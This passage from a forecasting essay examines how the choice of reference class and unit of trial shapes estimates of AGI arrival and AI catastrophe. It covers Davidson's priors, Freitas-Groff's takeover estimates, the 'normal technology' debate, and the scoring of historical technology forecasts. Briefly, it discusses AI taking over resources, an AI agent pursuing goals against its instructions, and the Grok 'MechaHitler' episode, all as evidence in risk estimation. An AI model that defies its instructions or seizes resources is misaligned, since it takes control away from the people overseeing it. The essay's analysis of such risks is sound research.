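He also warned that his list of achieved goals suffers from selection bias, since it omits the fields that failed, and said he had tried to allow for this in the conservative estimate. We can roughly estimate the size of that allowance. If each of the 11 goals had taken 75 years, the fields would have worked for 825 years in total. Adding 11 fields that tried for 150 years each and failed brings the total to 2,475 years, or one success every 225 years. It would take 16 or 17 such failures to lower the rate to one success every 300 years. That many failures is quite plausible, but nobody has counted them, and the most informative of his four classes depends on the number.

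It is easy to lose track of the unit even when the numbers are written down. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036, which covers sixteen years of trials rather than one. Using 4% as the first-year probability in the formula would produce a forecast of 15% instead of 4.2%.

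### Years, researchers and computing

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2030. Davidson therefore used two other definitions of a trial, one based on research and the other on computing.

The obvious unit of research is one person working for a year. With plain Laplace, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%, because the number of researchers was growing so fast that most of the research that would be done by 2036 had not happened yet. Davidson rejected this unit because, if the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, the yearly chance of success would start very small, become large and stay large. The model would then give the same high chance of success in the next year after a million years of failure as after a thousand. He instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far.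 On this definition, going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000, and a field that grows at a constant rate has the same number of trials every year.

He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, while AI research was growing by about 11%. Trials in AI therefore happen about two and a half times as fast as in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 years in a typical field and the next 16 as about 40, so the forecast is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The extra past failures lower the probability of AGI, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

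For computing, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and the cost of the most expensive training run to rise from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. He set the first-trial probability by comparing the importance of computing with that of research, and by using rough estimates of the computing in a human brain and in the whole of evolution. In some versions he started counting only when an AI system first used as much computing as a brain does in two weeks. That had happened shortly before 2020, so there were few failures to count, and the forecasts were higher.

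| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Changing only what counts as a trial raises the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%, though part of the increase for trials based on computing comes from their late start dates.

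The definition of a trial matters much less for 2100. Davidson's overall figures for that year combine three kinds of trial, but we can separate the three by using his central first-trial probability and a 1956 start for each.

| One trial | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 18% |
| 1% more research | 8% | 21% |
| 1% more computing | 9% | 22% |

The research row uses his assumption that growth in the number of researchers slows to 4.3% after 2036. The computing row assumes that spending on the largest training run levels off at $1 billion in 2036 and that computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every eight years. It leaves out the estimates based on brains and evolution, which is why it gives 9% for 2036 instead of 15%. The three rows end up close together because the rapid growth that separates them is mostly over by 2036. If the number of researchers kept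 growing by 11% a year until 2100, the research row would give 30%.

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (low 1%, high 18%) and 20% by 2100 (low 5%, high 35%). He also calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, which looks very low in 2026 given what AI can now do.

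If we allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and count in calendar years. A first-trial probability of 1 in 50 then gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1 in 10 gives 5.9% and Laplace's 1 in 2 gives only about 1%. This happens because someone who expected quick success should find impossibility the best explanation for 64 years of failure, which is another good reason not to start with a first-trial probability of 50%.

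### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Some readers rejected the whole approach. One commenter wrote that it was not remotely sane to treat AGI as a series of trials with a constant chance of success, because that implies each failure leaves researchers exactly where they were before. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. They concluded that the "semi-informative" prior is useless, because there is no clear-cut "first trial", and even if there were, we could not infer anything about later trials from its probability.

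Another commenter replied that much of invention really is like a lottery. Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb, and each had about the same chance of working as the one before. The critic answered that Edison came late in the development of electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece couldn't have made an electric bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and the first patent for one came about forty years before Edison's. A model of equally likely trials might fit his search for a filament, but it doesn't fit the whole history of electric light.

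The two commenters were using different units. A filament is a sensible trial because Edison could test thousands under nearly the same conditions, whereas a year of work on electric light isn't, because the chance of success was very different in 1700 and 1878. AGI research is more like the second case, so the critic is right that the yearly chance of success can't really have been constant since 1956.

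Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but thought it did little harm. Someone who believes that AGI was out of reach for the first ten years can start counting in 1966. He also tested models in which researchers have to solve several separate problems, so that the chance of success starts near zero, rises and then slowly declines. He set these models to give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as his original one. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one problem, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more problems to be solved made AGI by 2036 slightly more likely because it moved some of the probability from the early decades to later ones.

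This reply works only because the models include no information about how many problems are left, so they allow for there being just one. If we know that several independent problems remain, the forecast drops sharply. Suppose each has the 20% chance of being solved by 2036 that plain Laplace would give it. The chance of solving them all is then 4% if there are two and 0.8% if there are three. The critic's real complaint may be that we know something about which problems remain, while Davidson's imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, does not.

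Davidson pointed out that we can avoid the term "first trial" by starting with a belief about how much total time or effort AGI will take. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 years, followed by a long tail. This answers the objection that the number is meaningless, since most people can understand a guess about how long a project will take, but it doesn't make the guess any better supported.

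One of the academics who reviewed the report objected to giving a single probability, because it doesn't show how unsure we are. We would give 50% both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about, but we might want to bet on them differently. Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and worked through an example. Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. If four out of five equally credible forecasts put AGI far away and the fifth puts it near, preparing is worth only 0.6 on average, so someone who goes by the average won't prepare. But if AGI is far away, preparing yields 1 less than the other choice would have, and if AGI is near, not preparing yields 2 less. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret will therefore prepare.

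## Deciding what AI is a case of

Applied to a record of twenty safe fields and a thousand safe inventions, Laplace's rule gave AI a 4.8% chance of causing a catastrophe if it counts as a new field, and 0.1% if it counts as one new invention. The rule doesn't determine which it is, or whether AI should be grouped with inventions at all rather than with weapons, companies or species. Philosophers have argued about choices like this since John Venn raised the problem in 1866.

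### Rules for choosing a class

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have adequate statistics. An insurer assessing a 40-year-old smoker should use the death rate for 40-year-old smokers, not the rate for all adults, provided its records include enough of them. His student Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further wouldn't change the rate. If smokers who own dogs die at the same rate as smokers who don't, the insurer should ignore dog ownership and keep the larger sample.

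Neither rule works well for AI. The narrowest class that contains superhuman AI has no past members, and each step outward to find some adds things that are less like it. Salmon's rule produces a class that is too broad. No invention has ended civilization, so the observed rate is zero however inventions are grouped, and the broadest class that looks homogeneous is everything people have ever made. Salmon meant the true rates, which may well differ between reactors and spoons, but a record with no catastrophes can't reveal them.

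The rules also give no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example from the philosophy of law. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (The numbers as given do settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle would be real.)

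The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every leading account of probability, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies, either faces this problem or escapes it by giving no guidance. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief may believe anything about Alfred, but has to choose a class once the belief is supposed to fit the record. Hájek concluded that conditional probability is the basic quantity. Alfred has one chance of having sneaked in given that he is a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, but no single chance independent of such conditions. On this view, the 4.8% and the 0.1% are both acceptable as long as each is stated with its condition. But anyone deciding whether to build the technology still needs one number, and AI can be an invention, a field and several other things at once.

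Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be back within twelve weeks. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but their predictions differ for many individual patients. The hospital picks out the patients to whom the first model gives a much higher probability than the second. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. The first model predicts that 30% will return and the second predicts 10%, and 27% do. The second model's predictions are too low for this group, so the hospital corrects them and then looks for patients on whom the models still differ. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't go below zero, so the corrections must end, and by then the models nearly agree. Bringing two fairly good models within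 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients takes on the order of 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 records.

The method works because the patients in dispute form a reference class of their own, with outcomes that anyone can count. AI offers no such group, because a person who says 4.8% and one who says 0.1% disagree about a single event. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data resolves such a disagreement. Forecasters could run the procedure on thousands of small questions about technology, but they would then have to argue that skill at small questions carries over to the large one, which is another choice of reference class.

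### Six classes for superhuman AI

If no rule picks out one class, we can try several and see how far apart they are. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this in 2023 for AI more capable than people. These are his estimates for the first fifty years after such AI arrives:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
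| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next one causes human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect, or chance that a defect kills the user | Nearly 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that AI kills eight billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that an asteroid, engineered disease or similar threat kills everyone | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
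| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | No extinction estimate | None |

His overall range for extinction runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the averaging method alone makes a large difference. A weighted arithmetic mean of the classes gives about 4%, while a weighted geometric mean gives about 0.03%. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, almost the same as if the lower estimate were zero. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 0.33%, because it gives a tenfold difference the same weight whether the numbers are large or small.

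Several of the ranges are wide because the base rate depends on the unit of analysis. In the product-defect class, for example, manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but only about 2% of car components in use are under recall. Freitas-Groff thinks this class is not very informative, since hardly any recalled products cause anything comparable to a catastrophe.

The largest extinction figures come from the arrival of humans. About half of all large animal species died out soon after people reached them. Freitas-Groff asks whether humans are typical of intelligent newcomers. He knows of no other ape or primate that has wiped out another species, so he also divides the human total among all apes or primates.

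| What counts as an intelligent newcomer | Number of species | Average share of large-animal species lost to each |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| A great ape | 8 | 6.3% |
| A primate | 450 | 0.1% |

All three rates come from the same extinctions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. That could mean that intelligence is usually harmless to other species, which favours the bottom rows, or that it becomes dangerous only above some level that only humans have reached, which favours the top one. We can't tell which is right from one species. The human record does vary by place, though. People seem to have wiped out 62–80% of the large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares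 these sudden arrivals to AI that improves too fast for anyone to adapt.

The class of threatening inventions shows most clearly how the choice of unit affects the estimate. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that an observer might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He started from Jeffreys's prior, which gives a probability of 1 ÷ (2 + 2n) that the next such invention causes extinction after n safe ones.

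| How he counted | Safe cases implied by the result | Chance of extinction from the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | About 81 | 0.61% |
| Distinct categories of those inventions | 9 | 5.0% |
| Single inventions, under a second rule for what seemed threatening | About 7 | 6.33% |

Grouping the same inventions into categories raises the estimate about eightfold. To get the top figure, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies could plausibly be said to threaten extinction, and used that share to estimate how many past ones would have seemed threatening. The spread from 0.61% to 6.33% therefore reflects both the choice of unit and the choice of which inventions qualify, and either could account for most of it.

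As with the thousand inventions, the gap nearly disappears when both estimates cover the same number of inventions. Nine categories of nine inventions make 81, and the chance that at least one of the next nine inventions causes extinction is 5.1%, almost the same as the figure for a category. The safe record also rules out less than it seems to, since humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving nine categories even if each had a 40% chance of ending it.

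Freitas-Groff regards his figures for inventions as a rough upper bound, since they ignore everything else we know, including how long our species has lasted. He was more surprised by his estimates of how much AI might control. Governments and companies hold between 5% and 50% of various resources, and combining all the classes gave AI an average share of roughly 16% to 26% of the resources people now have. These shares are much higher than the extinction figures, partly because newcomers have taken over resources before, while humans have never gone extinct. He put the two together for lack of anything better, although a share of resources isn't a probability.

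### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the industrial revolution, the other compares it to the extinction of the mammoths, and neither can settle which comparison is right. For students' essays, he asked whether the new case resembles the old cases as much as the old cases resemble each other. For a forecast twenty years ahead, there may be a hundred possible reference classes, and he thinks choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

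A commenter answered with examples of long-range forecasts that would have been correct. People feared that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, while anyone who looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing at 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, flight, the moon landing and the internet, and asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about those. The reply was that none of them had changed the rate of growth much. Yudkowsky was treating inventions as the cases, and many of those had no precedent, while the other side was using twenty-year periods of economic growth, hardly any of which have been unusual since 1800.

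Yudkowsky's test is a good one, but how much two things differ depends on the question. Electricity, the computer and the internet differ in how much retraining they required of workers, and AI may be no more of an outlier in that respect than any of them, so the list can pass the test for a forecast of office productivity. It can still fail for a forecast of extinction, where the question is whether a technology might act against its makers. None of the three pursues goals, so they resemble each other closely in that respect and AI stands apart.

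Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not damning. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which one a person needs to reach a given number. In his collection, only the human-caused extinction of large animals suggests an extinction risk in the middle or high double digits, so anyone who holds such a view on historical grounds is relying on that one event.

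*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) objects instead that people use "outside view" for too many things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias by feel, and simply finding an idea too weird. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. Because the other uses were gaining credibility from evidence that reference classes improve forecasts, he proposed that people drop the term and name the method they were using. He calls a comparison with few cases and looser similarities an *analogy*, a definition that covers most comparisons of AI to electricity or mammoths.

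Kokotajlo's critics thought that banning the term went too far. One reviewer wrote that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that asking what someone means works better than banning the word. Another kept the term because he found it useful for distinguishing between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

Others defended the outside view with the findings of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. A question about a coup or an election also has dozens of possible reference classes and no rule for choosing among them. Yet the best forecasters typically began with a base rate and adjusted it, and people who reasoned only from the details of the case often did poorly. So base rates can still be useful when forecasters are free to choose the class. This argument has some merit, but Tetlock's questions mostly had answers within a year or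 so and concerned kinds of events that had happened before. His forecasters could therefore learn which classes worked, and nobody has had that practice with superhuman AI.

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, recommends consulting several reference classes at once. Manheim, a successful tournament forecaster, argues that every class depends on a model of the world. To forecast how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look up North Korean men of his age, a doctor might ask about his relatives (his brother died at 46, his grandfather at 82), and a political scientist might count dictators. The class that fits best is dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, and it has only one member. For AI, Manheim expects a dozen researchers to produce at least a dozen classes.

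Readers asked Manheim how to weight the reference classes, and one offered $100 to anybody who could solve the problem. Manheim answered that weights are better than nothing, but that a forecaster does best to start with a causal model and use reference classes to supply its numbers. For example, once we have a model of how share prices move, we need a history of how much they fluctuate, and which history we use matters less. That is good advice where such a model exists, but people arguing about AI disagree about the causal model itself. Using many reference classes gives a range of estimates but doesn't show which estimate in that range to choose.

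### Is AI like electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an influential paper written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" but expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Their argument divides progress into four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, *innovation* turns the methods into products, *adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread, which may require new laws and reorganized firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so fast invention doesn't guarantee fast diffusion. Electricity is the main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity, because factory owners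 gained little from electrifying their existing factories. The gains came when they redesigned buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where mistakes are costly. They had earlier collected about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals also had reason to be careful. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

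Whether AI is spreading slowly depends heavily on what one counts. The figures below are from 2024 and 2025, and the last four come from the critics of the normal-technology view.

| Unit | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| An American adult, August 2024 | 40% had used generative AI |
| An hour of work in the US, August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% involved it |
| A doctor | 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions |
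| A legal professional | 79%, up from 19% a year before |
| A programmer | 62% used AI to help write code |
| A US government employee | 51% used it daily or several times a week |

The first two rows describe the same country in the same month. If 40% of workers were users, those users spent between 1% and 9% of their working time using AI, or between half an hour and three and a half hours of a forty-hour week. Measured by number of users, generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost a lot and a chatbot costs nothing to try, and that PC owners may have used their machines for many more hours. They think generative AI has spread more slowly than the PC by some measures.

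The starting date also matters. If we start from ChatGPT, a product released in 2022, AI in 2026 is where electricity was in 1886, four years after Edison's station opened, and we could infer nothing from the absence of a large effect on productivity. But if the case is AI as a general-purpose technology and it began at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it took 66 years to reach a mass market, longer than electricity took.

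### The fastest adopter and the average one

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself. Even the boldest hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions to buy a sepsis predictor. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing without anyone's permission. On this account, the unit of adoption has changed from an institution to a person, so the record of how institutions adopted earlier technologies, including electricity in factories, is a poor guide.

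National productivity depends on the average adopter, while a disaster that needs only one careless user depends on the boldest one. The arithmetic is the same as for accidents and airlines. If each of 100 organizations has an independent 5% chance of putting a powerful system to some reckless use, the average organization is very cautious, but the chance that at least one of them does it is 99.4%.

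The AI Futures Project cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. If an AI company uses its models to build better models, no factory has to change its layout first. It also denies that hours of use measure importance, since an official could take a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly doesn't address their position. They don't believe self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, and better technical design can't remove those. They said they meant only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, which they called a very weak claim. They denied that they were sorting technologies into normal and abnormal.

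Electricity is a good precedent for AI's effect on wages and output because firms have to reorganize to use the technology, and they reorganize slowly. It is little help in predicting harm that a system does inside the company that built it, since that harm can happen without the technology spreading. This objection is weak only for someone who already accepts the view that benefits and risks come from deploying AI rather than from developing it. People who cite the slow electrification of factories as a reason to expect AI to be *safe* are applying the base rate to an outcome it doesn't measure.

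### Too broad a class, or none at all

A more basic complaint is that "technology" isn't one kind of thing. One campaigner against AI development wrote in 2023 that the word covers controlled fire, computer viruses, glucose monitors and butterfly hair clips, which have almost nothing in common except that somebody applied knowledge to make them. People who say technology has always turned out well tend to leave out nerve gas by classing it as a weapon. She argued that AI would fit just as well under "weapon" or "alien mind" as under "technology".

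A commenter defended the broad class by arguing that more examples give a better estimate, and that nobody has the evidence to assign AI to a narrower and more alarming group because nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist. More examples help only if they are relevant, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for sampling the wrong things. If we add 10,000 harmless hair clips to the thousand safe inventions, Laplace's rule lowers the estimated chance that the next invention is dangerous from 1 in 1,002 to 1 in 11,002. AI then looks eleven times safer, although we have learned nothing about it.

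The opposite complaint appeared in 2026, when another writer argued that the case for catastrophe rests on the premise that "AI is different". In his account, people who hold this premise respond to past examples of humans controlling dangerous groups by saying that superintelligence will be more capable, and to the limits computing power places on AI progress by saying that a clever enough system will find a way round them. Any base rate can be rejected by imagining a system powerful enough to break the comparison. He thought that because no observation can count against the premise, well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%. He added that grand deductive arguments about the future have a bad record, and mentioned the Russian revolutionaries, whose factions debated everything except the considerations that turned out to matter for economic development.

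That last point is itself a base rate, but nobody has listed the arguments that "this time is different" and checked how many were right. Such a list would have to include the physicists who said it about the atomic bomb. A reader of the essay replied that some differences are plain. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, the reader argued, but no one could describe how they would have, whereas with AI the mechanism is obvious.

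Still, the charge is fair against anyone who invokes the difference only when a comparison becomes inconvenient. To be legitimate, a difference must be specific and stated in advance, along with the base rate it should change. "Software can be copied at almost no cost" is a reason to expect faster adoption than electricity had, and that expectation would look mistaken if AI's share of working hours stayed near 3% for twenty years. "It will be too intelligent for precedents to apply" changes every rate at once and gives no specific prediction. The normal-technology view is partly open to the same objection. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should shift their opinion, because their thesis concerns the speed of AI's effects rather than of its progress. The thesis can still be tested against those effects, though the two camps disagree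 even about how fast AI is spreading now.

### Updating on AI's own record

A base rate is a starting point. Freitas-Groff suggests that people then adjust it for arguments and evidence about AI in particular by asking how much likelier the evidence would be if the danger were real. A probability of 4.8% is odds of about 1 to 20. Evidence that is ten times likelier if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't raises those odds to 10 to 20, which is a probability of 33%. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 0.1% to just 1%.

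| How many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real | AI as a new field | AI as one new invention |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | 83% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% |

The first person's odds are fifty times the second's in every row. Even if they agree on every new fact and how much it should change the odds, their odds will still differ by that factor because they chose different units. Only very strong evidence makes this difference unimportant. The first person needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 20 to think a catastrophe more likely than not, and the second needs evidence that multiplies them by about 1,000.

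Evidence that strong is hard to find in AI's record so far, and that record has its own unit problem. Freitas-Groff searched a database of AI incidents going back to 1982 for "critical" ones, which killed or nearly killed many people, or caused or nearly caused serious disruption on a national or global scale. To work out how often an AI system has a critical incident, he had to decide what counts as a system.

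| What counts as one case | Share with a critical incident |
|---|---|
| An AI company | 0.03% |
| A major AI company | 11% |
| All the major companies' histories, run again | 65% |
| All AI companies' histories, run again | 99% |

The numbers imply about five companies in 14,500, and one in nine of the major ones. Extrapolating from them to extinction is guesswork. When he fitted a normal distribution to annual deaths, the chance of eight billion deaths came out as zero. A Pareto distribution, which allows for rare, enormous events, gave as much as 1 in 10,000 a year. Neither distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he puts almost no trust in the result.

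People also disagree about what a single incident shows. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it questions. The AI Futures Project takes this as evidence that fear of errors doesn't slow anyone down. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a similar case, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers apparently hadn't expected. They treated it as a failure of testing in a low-stakes product.

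Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about how likely such an episode would be if AI were *not* going to be catastrophic. Suppose it is 90% likely in a dangerous world. Someone who thinks companies release half-tested products all the time might put it at 80% in a safe world, which gives a factor of 1.125 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 4.8% to 5.3%. Someone who thinks a controllable technology would seldom behave like that might say 30%, which gives a factor of three and raises the probability to 13%. Observing the incident doesn't show which estimate is right, because each rests on a view of how ordinary technologies behave, and so on another base rate.

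How much evidence several incidents provide depends on whether they are independent. Suppose there are three reports of misbehaviour, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds of danger by eight, which raises a 4.8% probability to 29%. If all three models misbehaved because of the same training flaw, the second and third reports add almost nothing, and the probability rises only to about 9%. Incident counts also rise when more people use AI and when companies become more willing to publish their failures, neither of which makes the technology more dangerous.

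A person can also easily count one fact twice. They might class AI as a new species rather than an invention because it pursues goals. That choice alone raises Freitas-Groff's average from 3.9% to 6.7%, and choosing humans as the only relevant species raises it to 50%. If the same person then reads that an AI agent has pursued a goal against its instructions, only the violation of its instructions is new evidence, because the prior already reflects that AI pursues goals.

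## Testing base rates against the record of technology forecasts

Two people who start from different units can read the same news about AI for years and still disagree. They can make some progress by asking which unit would have done better at predicting things that have already happened. Nearly any unit looks good on the cases that somebody used to choose it, so a fair test needs cases that played no part in the choice:

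1. Fix the unit, the outcome and the rule for turning a count into a probability.
2. Calculate the base rate from some of the cases and hold out the rest. With historical cases it makes sense to split by date, because nobody in 1970 could have used a case from 1990.
3. Give each held-out case a probability.
4. Score the probabilities against what happened.

The usual score is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of

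(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they give the probability they really believe, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

Suppose we want to predict which of four imaginary technological trends contain a large jump. AI Impacts gives two rates for such jumps, 32% of trends or 0.1% of the years in a trend. The first rate gives every trend a 32% probability, while the second gives longer trends a higher probability.

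| Held-out trend | Jump? | Forecast from counting trends | Forecast from counting years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years long | No | 32% | 5% |
| 50 years long | No | 32% | 5% |
| 500 years long | No | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 years long | Yes | 32% | 63% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Counting years scores better here because the jump came in the longest trend. If it had come in one of the short trends, counting years would have scored about twice as badly as counting trends. The test therefore shows whether the chance of a jump builds up with time, which we can't learn from the two base rates alone. But it requires both units to forecast the same event, and it needs far more than four cases. Even with a hundred outcomes, luck typically moves the observed share by about five percentage points, so we need at least that many to tell a 60% rate from a 70% one.

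### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" About 45 of the hundred received an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The experts gave high ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

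In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident in their list of 100 likely innovations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. About 45% of the hundred came true. If they gave each a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

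The overall rate of 45% also combines fields with very different rates. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, but less than about half in each of the others. If 20 of the hundred forecasts were about computers and communication, 16 of those came true, as did 29 of the other 80 (36%). Someone who applied the overall rate to a forecast about computers would have greatly underestimated its chance of being correct.

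### One forecast or several?

Human hibernation takes up two places on Kahn and Wiener's list, one for hours or days and one for months or years, so it counts as two failures. Lasers take up one place, although the entry mentions eight uses, including welding, communication and power transmission. Nuclear explosives also have a single entry, with four uses. Dividing the entries differently changes the score:

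| How we divide the list | Correct | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Kahn and Wiener wrote it | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Lasers become eight forecasts, seven of them correct | 51 | 107 | 48% |
| Nuclear explosives become four forecasts, all wrong | 45 | 103 | 44% |
| Every correct forecast becomes three | 135 | 190 | 71% |
| Every wrong forecast becomes three | 45 | 210 | 21% |

Nobody would use the last two rules on purpose, but a scorer who splits forecasts wherever it seems natural will probably split more successes than failures. This is because we can easily list the parts of a technology that exists, while a technology that never arrived tends to stay a single idea.

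Vague forecasts cause the same problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. If it counts as one forecast, the scorer can make it right or wrong by choosing a meaning. If it is split into three, one for each number of people, the forecast for thousands is right and the one for billions is wrong. By contrast, anyone can grade the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about ten parts per million too high.

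Muehlhauser reviewed the forecasting record for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from that record. Most forecasters were vague and gave no probabilities, and nobody recorded how a simple rule would have done on the same questions. Without that comparison, we can't tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Many forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

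### Accuracy by field and horizon

These problems make it risky to compare one study's accuracy figure with another's. The main studies used different samples and different rules:

| Study | Forecasts scored | When a forecast counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Eight judges gave it an average of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
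| Mullins | 435 | The same rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 73–89%, depending on the measure |

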